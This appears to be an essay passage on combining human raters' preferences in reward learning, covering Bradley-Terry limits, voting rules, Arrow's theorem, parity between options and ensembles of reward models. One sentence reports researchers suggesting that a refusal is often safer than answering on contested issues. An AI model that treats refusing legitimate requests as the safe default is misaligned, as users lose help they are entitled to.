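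The Bradley-Terry model links larger reward gaps to more lopsided choices, so we can sometimes infer how much one person cares from many of their choices, but we can't do this for an anonymous crowd. Suppose 60% of choices favor X over Y. In a uniform population, every rater might have a reward gap of 0.41 favoring X and choose it 60% of the time. In a divided population, 80 raters in 100 might have a gap of 1.1 favoring X and choose it 75% of the time, while the other 20 have a gap of 7 favoring Y and almost never choose X. Both populations choose X about 60% of the time, but the average reward favors X by 0.41 in the uniform population and Y by 0.52 in the divided one.

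Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are at least two options and two types of rater, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices, however many choices it collects. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that standard training does give this ranking in the special case where raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. An option that some people love and others hate can break this condition.

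Knowing which choices came from the same rater helps show how much raters differ. If each rater compares X and Y twice and her answers are independent, both answers favor X 36% of the time in the uniform population and 45% in the divided one. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices by the same person to estimate how much the reward gap varies between raters, and adjust the DPO objective to allow for it. The adjustment is approximate and works best when the gaps do not vary too much.

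If one rater of each type judges every pair, the average reward gap between two options can be calculated exactly. The odds that all the raters choose X, rather than all choosing Y, are the product of their individual odds, so the logarithm of those odds is the sum of their reward gaps. Dividing by the number of types gives the average. But this calculation uses only the pairs on which every type agrees. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of the kind DPO uses must discard the remaining pairs to recover the average. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores uses all the data but takes more compute.

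The researchers tested the exact method on three simulated types of rater, who liked long, short and medium-length text respectively. The learned reward agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary reward learning. The exact method also used more votes, because the researchers redrew the three votes on each pair until all three matched.

Even these methods do not quite measure how much people care, because choices show the size of a reward gap only relative to the noise in those choices. For example, a rater who always picks the longer letter out of habit will seem to care very strongly about length.

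### Four rules for the same raters

Suppose, though, that a developer does know how much each rater values the three answers, on a common scale from 0 to 10:

| Answer | Each of the 55 raters | Each of the 45 raters | Average | Worst-off rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 4 | 6.75 | 4 |
| Y | 5 | 6 | 5.45 | 5 |
| Z | 1 | 5 | 2.80 | 1 |

X has the highest average and wins a majority vote against each of the others. Y wins the Borda count and is best for the worst-off rater.

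#### Average utility

The best-known defense of averaging comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Greaves (2017) sets out his two arguments in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first is a theorem about lotteries over outcomes. It assumes that the rankings of lotteries by how good they are for each person, and by how good they are overall, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better for someone. It follows that the overall ranking is given by the sum of everyone's utilities, on suitably chosen scales. In the second argument, an observer has an equal chance of being anyone in the group. She would prefer X, because a 55% chance of 9 and a 45% chance of 4 has an expected value of 6.75, compared with 5.45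 for Y.

The difficulty is choosing the scales. Tripling the scores of the 45 raters changes none of their choices, even between lotteries, but it gives Y the higher average, 10.85 to 10.35. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* lists among Harsanyi's premises an impartiality axiom that gives everyone equal weight. Applying that axiom requires comparisons of welfare between people, which pairwise choices do not provide.

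Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that utilities derived from preferences about lotteries may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory gave it one, so the dispute is mostly about words. For raters, a bigger problem is that expected utility theory assumes complete preferences, and a rater torn between warmth and clarity may not have them. Greaves also mentions an objection by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their tastes but not over their factual beliefs. If a rater prefers a response because she is wrong about what comforts widows, it is hard to see why her preference should count toward the total.

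#### Majority

Majority voting has a strong claim to fairness when there are two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always responds to a change of mind by breaking a tie or strengthening the favored option's position. It also leaves the fewest people with the option they like less, but it ignores how much those people mind, as in the Pell Grants case.

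With three options, majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of raters rank the answers X, Y, Z, a third Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, then two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result that cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, but that cannot be true of every population. If every ranking of three options is equally likely, the chance of a cycle approaches about 9% as raters are added. When an odd number of raters differ only in the weight they put on warmth, a cycle is impossible, because the majority on every pair of letters agrees with the rater whose weight is in the middle. Cycles become possible when letters differ in a third quality.

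A maximal lottery deals with cycles by choosing among the options at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery beats it by majority on average. It also has a good guarantee about average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures a method's "distortion", which is the best possible average utility divided by the average the method achieves. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, when raters choose very decisively, the worst-case distortion of standard reward learning without a penalty is at least about twice that of a maximal lottery. No method that uses one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee appreciably less distortion than the lottery. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

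#### Borda count

Borda count favors answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable. All 100 raters rank Y first or second, while 45 rank X last. Each rater gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it, so the method avoids comparing people's scales. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, defends Borda count by arguing that it is too strict to require the ranking of X and Y to depend only on how people rank those two. His weaker condition lets the ranking also depend on how many options each person places between them. The 45 raters place Z between Y and X, which suggests a stronger preference for Y than if the two were adjacent.

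But the number of options in between depends on what is on the list. If Z is just a slightly worse copy of Y, its position is not evidence of how much the 45 dislike X. Borda count can also favor options that few people love. Shirali and colleagues imagine that a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but medium ones win the Borda count. A majority would also choose medium summaries, so this problem comes from ignoring strength of preference in general.

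Raters can also gain by lying. If 36 of the 55 who prefer X falsely say they prefer Z to Y, Y's total falls from 145 to 109 and X wins with 110. Contractors rarely have a reason to do this, but a company or political group might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which raters never gain by lying. Its main example is random dictatorship, which adopts the preferences of one rater chosen at random. Here it would choose X 55% of the time and Y 45%. But it will occasionally follow a rater whose favorite everyone else dislikes.

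#### The worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society would choose the arrangement that is best for whoever ends up worst off. This principle favors Y, which gives nobody less than 5, and it favors telling students about Pell Grants. The MaxMin-RLHF method follows it by training a language model to do as well as possible for its least satisfied group of users.

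This rule ignores how many raters give a low score, so it would still choose Y if only one rater in 10,000 scored X at 4. It also depends on where each person's scale starts. If we add 3 to every score from the 45 raters, X becomes best for the worst-off, with a minimum of 7 compared with 5 for Y. Adding 3 changes neither the raters' choices nor which answer has the highest average. Shirali and colleagues conclude that only averaging, perhaps with unequal weights, gives a well-defined goal when the data consist only of choices. A developer who has other information, such as which students need financial aid, can still protect the worst-off.

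Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a similar kind of caution on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. A standard reward model trained on both sets of judgments scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to elicit harm. They then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the bottom 1% of that range. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the same model's average score gave a rate of 32%, so the improvement came from using the low end of the range. However, the conflict in this dataset was between two sets of instructions, not between people's values.

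### Where Arrow's theorem applies

None of the four rules is without a serious cost, and a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow explains part of the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions for combining people's rankings. The rule must:

- work for any set of individual rankings;
- always produce a complete ranking without cycles;
- put one option above another if everyone does;
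- not simply follow one person's preferences;
- rank any two options only by how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting can produce cycles. Borda count breaks the last condition. When the lying raters moved Z above Y, X overtook Y, even though no rater had changed their ranking of X and Y.

Arrow's theorem does not apply when there are only two options, or when people's preferences differ only in a limited way, such as in how much weight they give to warmth. It also does not apply to averaging or protecting the worst-off, because these rules compare utility between people, which Arrow thought made no sense. Sen showed that measuring how much each person cares does not remove the impossibility unless the measurements can be compared between people. The unanimity ranking avoids the theorem by leaving some pairs unranked.

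Another option is to collect grades instead of rankings, provided that raters mean the same thing by each grade. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used two grades, "acceptable" and "not acceptable". For each of 107 prompts about life in Malaysia, three Malaysians judged three answers separately. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so picking a single winner would have hidden an acceptable alternative. But raters accepted answers 65% of the time, and if they had done so at random, a majority would have accepted at least two answers for about 80% of prompts. The result therefore shows that people often accept several answers, but it is weak evidence that they agree on which ones.

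### Who counts as equally rational

So far, we have treated all 100 raters as equally rational. In practice, the developer usually decides whose choices count by hiring raters, writing their instructions and removing those who fail quality checks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that if the raters are unrepresentative, the trained model will not reflect society's preferences.

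Excluding less competent raters can improve the result when the question has a correct answer. An expert who is right 80% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two people who are each right 55% of the time, because that vote is right only 70% of the time. But a developer has to measure competence on questions with known answers, such as whether A is better than a clearly worse option, C. How reliably raters prefer A to C shows how careful they are, but not whose preference between A and B is reasonable. Scoring raters by how often they agree with the majority is worse, since it can treat a careful minority as careless.

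The developer can err by admitting biased raters or by excluding reasonable ones. For the 100 raters above, these are the smallest numbers of each that could change the winner, if the biased raters all oppose it as strongly as the form allows:

| Rule | Winner | Biased raters admitted | Reasonable raters excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | X | 11 | 11 |
| Borda count | Y | 18 | 18 |
| Average, scores from 0 to 10 | X | 14 | 33 |
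| Worst-off rater | Y | 1 | 45 |

Protecting the worst-off rater is the method most vulnerable to bias, because one person can block Y by scoring it 0. It is also the method least affected by excluding reasonable people, because Y stays first as long as one of the 45 remains. Protecting groups instead of individuals reduces a lone biased rater's influence, but the developer must then decide which groups to recognize, and whether people who always want flattery are one of them. Averaging withstands bias only because the form limits scores to 10, and without a limit one rater could change the result.

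Political philosophers have faced the same problem with voters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Estlund accepts that some people may be more competent than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. The comparison is imperfect, because a contractor who loses a rating job is not ruled by the other raters. But users who share her preferences have a similar complaint if the model serves them according to other people's preferences.

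Developers can reduce both risks by excluding individual judgments instead of people. A choice of C over A is a mistake at any weight on warmth, so they can discard it and keep the same rater's choice of B over A. They still have to decide which weights are permissible. A rater who gives warmth a weight of 0.35 would count as reasonable if the permissible range started at 0.3, but not if it started at 0.4. Putting the range to a vote would not avoid the problem, because developers would first have to decide who could vote.

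## Keeping several acceptable rankings and acting on them

A developer can keep every ranking that a reasonable person might hold instead of merging the raters' rankings into one. The developer then puts one option above another only where all of those rankings agree, as the unanimity ranking does.

In the example with answers X, Y and Z, 55 raters ranked them X, Y, Z and 45 ranked them Y, Z, X. Suppose both rankings are permissible. Both put Y above Z, so Y is better than Z. They disagree about how X compares with Y and Z, so X is not ranked against either. If a system may choose any option that no other option beats, it can choose X or Y but not Z. The number of raters behind each ranking makes no difference, so a split of 99 to 1 would give the same result.

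This test can allow options that no permissible ranking puts first. Suppose a letter M scores 5.8 for both warmth and clarity, and the permissible weights on warmth run from 0.4 to 0.6. M beats the warm letter A at weights below 0.45 and the clear letter B at weights above 0.55. Neither A nor B beats M at every permissible weight, so the test allows M, even though at least one of them beats it at each weight. A stricter test would allow only options that come first in some permissible ranking, which would exclude M.

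Whether M should fail depends on what the weights represent. If one weight is correct but nobody knows which, M is a sensible hedge because it is worth 5.8 at any weight, while A or B might be worth only 5.6. If all the weights are equally justified, there is no unknown correct weight, so M has no value as a hedge.

### Several reward models that must agree

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, compare permissible rankings to the members of a jury. The jury finds one option better only if every juror ranks it higher. A person torn between two options is like someone with several jurors in her head.

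Wang proposes building an AI system this way. It would have several reward models, each giving slightly different weights to the same objectives. If they all favor one option, the system prefers it. If they all score two options equally, it is indifferent, and if they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. Two reward models are enough for the letters, one with a weight of 0.4 on warmth and one with 0.6:

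| Comparison | Model at 0.4 | Model at 0.6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A by 2.60 | A by 3.40 | A is better |
| A+ and A | A+ by 0.04 | A+ by 0.06 | A+ is better |
| A and B | B by 0.80 | A by 0.80 | Hard choice |
| A+ and B | B by 0.76 | A+ by 0.86 | Hard choice |

The system ranks A+ above A but leaves the choice between A+ and B open. This is the pattern expected in the small-improvement test when options are on a par, and a single reward model cannot produce it.

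Indifference is harder to detect because learned scores are almost never exactly equal. If two letters differ only by a harmless synonym, the reward models will either all rank the same letter slightly higher or disagree, and the disagreement will be mistaken for a hard choice. Slightly improving one option could distinguish indifference from a hard choice. If the models differ over the synonym by only 0.01, adding a tenth of a point of warmth to one letter will be enough to make them all rank it higher, but the same improvement will not make them agree about A+ and B.

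Wang presents the idea as conceptual, has not tested it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model. A bigger difficulty is that someone has to decide which sets of weights to include. Developers can already train several reward models on the same data from different random starting points, but those models differ because each has learned imperfectly, and more data should bring them closer together. The models in Wang's proposal should continue to differ however much data they have, since the proposal assumes that no single set of weights is correct.

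### Matching the split among raters

Another approach derives the set of reward models from the raters' choices. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) give each reward model a weight and aim for what they call pairwise calibration. For every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score one answer higher should match the share of raters who prefer it. If 70 in 100 raters prefer A to B, models with 70% of the weight should score A higher.

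The set of rankings can be fairly small. If a developer could draw k raters at random and copy their complete rankings, the expected squared error for a pair with a true share of p would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 raters, the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points. In practice, nobody observes complete rankings. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable unless P equals NP, even for a single prompt with known shares.

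They therefore use an approximate method, training one reward model on the raters' shares, then training each new model on the remaining errors and readjusting the weights after adding it. They built a set of eight models for each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to match the shares better than any single model that gives a yes-or-no output for each pair. The gains tapered off at around six models.

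Predicting a 70/30 split is a weak test of a set of reward models, because a single Bradley-Terry model can do it too. The set's advantage is that it keeps different points of view separate. One reward model can give higher scores to warm answers and another to clear ones, and the developer can train a language model on each.

However, these points of view may not belong to any actual raters. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair among three answers. Half might rank them X, Y, Z and half Z, Y, X, in which case Y is nobody's favorite. Or half might rank them Y, Z, X and half X, Z, Y, in which case Z is nobody's favorite. Both sets of rankings are perfectly calibrated. Halpern and colleagues accept that paired choices cannot show which set is right, and look for any set that fits.

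A calibrated set also reproduces raters' mistakes. If five in 100 raters choose the poor letter C over A, reward models with 5% of the weight must also choose C. A system that required unanimity among these models would then not rank A above C. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outliers from a calibrated set with a limited loss of accuracy. But their theorem counts a model as an outlier only if it disagrees with raters more than twice as often as the best possible model. In MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so even the best model disagrees with a randomly chosen rater at least 37% of the time. An outlier would therefore have to disagree more than 74% of the time.

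### Adding up preferences without a common scale

John Harsanyi's argument for adding up people's utilities assumes that everyone has complete preferences. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop this assumption. In their model, each person has a set of utility functions and finds one lottery at least as good as another only if all her functions agree. Society has a set of functions too. They prove that if society finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone does, then, under a technical condition, each of society's functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person, with no negative weights. Society may therefore have many such sums instead of Harsanyi's single one.

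Having many sums is useful when a developer does not know how to compare people's scales. In the earlier table of scores for X, Y and Z, suppose that a point from the 45 raters could be worth anywhere from one to three times as much as a point from the 55. X has the highest average at one end of that range and Y at the other, but Z comes last throughout. So X and Y are both better than Z, and neither is better than the other.

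The raters' own rankings did not determine whether X was better than Z, but a rough limit on how much the scales can differ did. The theorem allows society's ranking to be more or less complete than any individual's, but it does not determine which sums society should include.

### How one ranking can erase the others' agreement

The more rankings a developer accepts, the fewer comparisons they all agree on. If one person's ranking is the exact reverse of another's, the two agree on no pair. Accepting the ranking of one such rater among 10,000 would leave the system free to choose any option, including letter C.

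Occasional mistakes by raters would cause similar damage if the developer applied the rule directly to their choices. If 100 raters each mistakenly choose C over A 5% of the time, the chance that all of them choose A is 0.6%. The developer therefore has to identify the permissible rankings before looking for agreement among them. A small change in the range of permissible weights can change the result. Raising A's clarity to 5.4 makes A better than B if the weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, but not if they start at 0.35.

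It is tempting to require near-unanimity instead. Hájek and Rabinowicz call one option "almost better" than another if nearly all permissible rankings put it higher, but they show that a sequence of such steps can lead somewhere worse. Their example has four options, here called P, Q, R and S, and three permissible rankings:

| | Highest | Second | Third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | R | Q | P | S |
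| Ranking 2 | Q | P | S | R |
| Ranking 3 | P | S | R | Q |

Two of the three rankings put Q above P, two put R above Q, and two put S above R. A system that followed two-thirds majorities could therefore move from P to Q, then to R, and then to S, even though all three rankings put P above S. With a higher threshold, the same thing can happen over a longer sequence. With 101 options arranged in the same pattern, each step agrees with 99% of the rankings, but every ranking puts the last option below the first.

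Another way to relax unanimity is to ignore people who cannot compare the two options in question. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, shows that this can also produce cycles. Suppose one person ranks P above Q and Q above R but cannot compare S with anything. Another ranks R above S and S above P but cannot compare Q with anything. If one person's preference decides whenever the other cannot compare the options, P is better than Q, Q than R, R than S, and S than P. Sakamoto proves that cycles can occur in groups of any size, even if the rule applies only when all but one person share a strict preference and the last person does not object. To rule out cycles, society must sometimes let a person who cannot compare two options block what everyone else prefers.

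### Choosing between two letters on a par

A system that has ruled out C still has to write either A or B. It could always write A, flip a coin, or write each letter as often as users prefer it. It could also adapt to the user or ask her. Of the earlier 100 users, 70 prefer A, and each user loses 0.8 points when she gets the letter she likes less. If the system always writes A, users lose 24 points in total. If it matches the 70/30 split, they lose 33.6. Flipping a coin leads to the largest loss of the three, 40 points, because half of all users get the letter they like less.

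Matching the split among raters or flipping a coin can still be worthwhile when variety matters, as when many of a widow's friends use the same model. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling from a calibrated set for creative work such as stories. On highly contested issues, they suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the split.

Adapting to the user removes the loss if the system knows what she prefers. Halpern and colleagues suggest matching each request to the language model in the set that best fits the user's declared preference. They also keep the set small, partly because extreme personalization could reinforce people's biases.

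A limit on personalization makes more sense when the user requests something meant for another person. If a user puts a weight of only 0.1 on warmth, the system could write her condolence letter at 0.4, the nearest permissible weight, because the letter is meant to comfort someone else. Overriding her taste would be harder to justify in a story that only she will read.

When the system does not know what a user prefers, the natural solution is to ask her. Always writing A loses the average user 0.24 points per letter, so a question is worthwhile if answering it burdens her by less than that. If the answer also applies to her next nine letters, the limit rises to 2.4 points. The question should let her say that she has no preference because, as Benavoli and colleagues showed, someone who is torn but has to choose can look careless.

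### Should a person make the hard choices?

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang makes a more general case for involving people. She proposes designing machines to recognize hard choices, meaning choices between options on a par, and bringing in a person when one arises. Her examples include whether to become a physician or an architect, and whether to have children or devote oneself to a career.

Her argument depends on what makes an arbitrary choice acceptable. She thinks the relation between the options permits a coin flip if they are incomparable, or if it is uncertain or indeterminate which is better, but never if they are on a par. This is persuasive for careers, where a machine cannot make a person's commitment for them, but less so for condolence letters.

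Wang objects that handing every hard choice to a person is often impractical. A self-driving car may face many such choices, and a driver who had to make them all would gain little from the car and might be in danger. People also build some systems so that they no longer have to make certain decisions. Wang accepts that the stakes matter. It seems fine to choose arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not between fighting the Nazis and staying home with an elderly mother, the choice Jean-Paul Sartre's student faced.

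The two positions are closer than they first appear. Chang rules out a coin flip only because of how the options relate to each other, and she treats saving time as a separate kind of reason. Her claim is therefore compatible with making a quick arbitrary choice in an emergency.

People can also make a hard choice in advance. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating livers for transplant in the United States. The researchers identified the rules that could not be improved on one measure, such as deaths or regional inequality, without doing worse on another, and left policymakers to choose among them. Once policymakers have chosen a rule, a computer can rank the patients for each liver.

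Wang also considers letting AI systems resolve hard choices themselves by changing their own objectives, as people do when they reconsider their priorities. No known system can do this the way people can. If one could, it might adopt goals that its users do not share, and its decisions would become harder to explain.

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone, such as the rule for allocating livers or a hospital's standard letter to bereaved families. These can't be personalized, and asking people will only reveal that they disagree. The unanimity ranking can still narrow the options before a vote. With X, Y and Z, it removes Z, and X then beats Y by 55 to 45 under both majority voting and the Borda count.

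Under the Borda count, though, one rater's opinion of Z can change the choice between X and Y. Suppose one of the 55 raters puts Z above Y, and her ranking is also permissible. Y is then no longer better than Z, so Z stays on the ballot, and Y wins the Borda count by 144 to 110. Majority voting avoids this problem here, because X still beats both others.

### A series of reasonable swaps

Acting on an incomplete ranking can go wrong when a system makes several choices in a row. Suppose a system is revising A+ and accepts any new draft that is not worse than the current one. B is not worse than A+, so the system may replace A+ with B. A is not worse than B, so the system may then replace B with A. Each swap seems reasonable, but the system ends up with a worse letter than it started with. Philosophers call a version of this a money pump, because someone could charge the system a small fee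 to turn A back into A+ and then start again.

The loss can be much larger than the difference between A+ and A. In this series, each draft is on a par with the one before it:

| Draft | Warmth | Clarity | Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 5.60 | 6.40 |
| After swap 1 | 4 | 6.7 | 5.62 | 5.08 |
| After swap 2 | 5.9 | 4 | 4.76 | 5.14 |
| After swap 3 | 4 | 5.3 | 4.78 | 4.52 |
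| After swap 4 | 4.9 | 4 | 4.36 | 4.54 |

Each swap raises the score slightly at one weight and lowers it by more at the other. The last draft is as clear as A but scores more than three points lower on warmth. An advantage of a single reward model is that it would prevent this, because a system that never accepts a lower score cannot end up with one.

A system with several rankings can get the same protection by using one of them for the whole task. Replacing A+ with B makes sense only at weights below 0.494, and replacing B with A only at weights above 0.5, so no single weight supports both swaps. The system could use a different weight for the next user without risking this kind of loss.

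The system could also keep a record of its earlier drafts and reject any draft that is worse than one it has given up. If it had given up A+, it would reject A. A system that started with B may replace it with A, but the system that started with A+ has a reason to reject A that the other lacks, because it could have kept something better. This is a reply to a critic who might object that the past should not matter because the drafts are the same in both cases.

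A third policy is to replace a draft only when every permissible ranking favors the new one. This never makes the letter worse, but it gives the first draft too much influence. A system that began with B would keep it even when A would have served the user equally well.

The swap argument therefore counts against treating "not worse" as permission to switch at every step. It does not show that A and B must be equal, or that one must be better.

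### Gambles between options on a par

Another objection concerns lotteries, so it matters for any system that randomizes. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) imagines a consumer who has no preference between keeping her current fruit and trading two oranges for four apples. She also has no preference between keeping it and trading two apples for four oranges. If she flips a coin to decide which trade to make, she gains one apple and one orange on average. She would like that gain, so it seems that she should prefer the coin flip to keeping her current fruit, even though she does not prefer either of its outcomes to what she already has.

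The principle behind this worry, which Lederman calls Negative Dominance, is that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The unanimity ranking violates this principle if each permissible ranking judges lotteries by their expected value. A coin flip between letters A and B is worth 6 at every weight, because changing the weight raises the value of one letter by as much as it lowers the value of the other. The compromise letter M is worth 5.8 at every weight. All permissible rankings therefore favor the coin flip over M, but neither A nor B is better than M.

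Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, turn the principle into an argument against incomparability, which they define broadly enough to include parity. Suppose that life as an artist and life as a banker are on a par, and that a slightly improved artist's life is still on a par with the banker's. A coin decides the lives of two people, Ann and Bob:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
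| Different lives | Ann is an artist, Bob a banker | Ann is a banker, Bob an artist |
| Same life | Both are artists, with the improvement | Both are bankers |

In both lotteries, each person has an even chance of each career, but the "same life" lottery improves the artist's life. This makes it better for both Ann and Bob, so it seems better overall. But none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the "different lives" lottery, because the artist's and banker's lives are on a par. By Negative Dominance, it cannot be better overall. If Negative Dominance is correct, and whatever is better for each person is better overall, the two lives cannot be on a par.

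Someone who believes in parity can reject the principle that a lottery is better overall if it is better for each person. Tarsney and colleagues mention that egalitarians may have grounds to reject it, because a lottery can improve everyone's prospects while guaranteeing an unequal result. It is also unclear whether people benefit from a chance at a better life if they don't end up getting that life. But neither reason is specific to parity.

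Lederman considers keeping Negative Dominance and giving up Independence, another standard principle. Under Independence, a person who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it if, whichever she chooses, there is the same fixed chance that she will get a third lottery instead. Lederman constructs a consistent theory that keeps only a weaker form of this principle. A developer who adopted this theory could no longer compare lotteries by their expected value at each permissible weight. Danan and colleagues' version of Harsanyi's theorem would no longer apply either, because it assumes Independence.

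Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural response for believers in incomparability is to reject Negative Dominance, and they offer a weaker principle to replace it. In every acceptable completion of the ranking, where all pairs have an order, some outcome of the better lottery must rank above some outcome of the other, but it need not be the same outcome each time. The "same life" lottery meets this condition. If the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, then two improved artists' lives are better than one ordinary artist's life and one banker's. If the banker's life is better, then two bankers' lives are better than that pair.

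The coin flip between A and B also passes, because at every permissible weight at least one of them beats M. The weaker principle fits the unanimity ranking well, since both rely on what holds in every acceptable ranking. Tarsney and colleagues also give some independent reason to doubt the original pair of principles by showing that the two can conflict in cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even when every outcome is comparable with every other.

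Rejecting Negative Dominance still has a drawback. A developer whose system flips a coin between A and B can defend the flip, but once the system has written A, the developer cannot say that the widow received a better letter than M.
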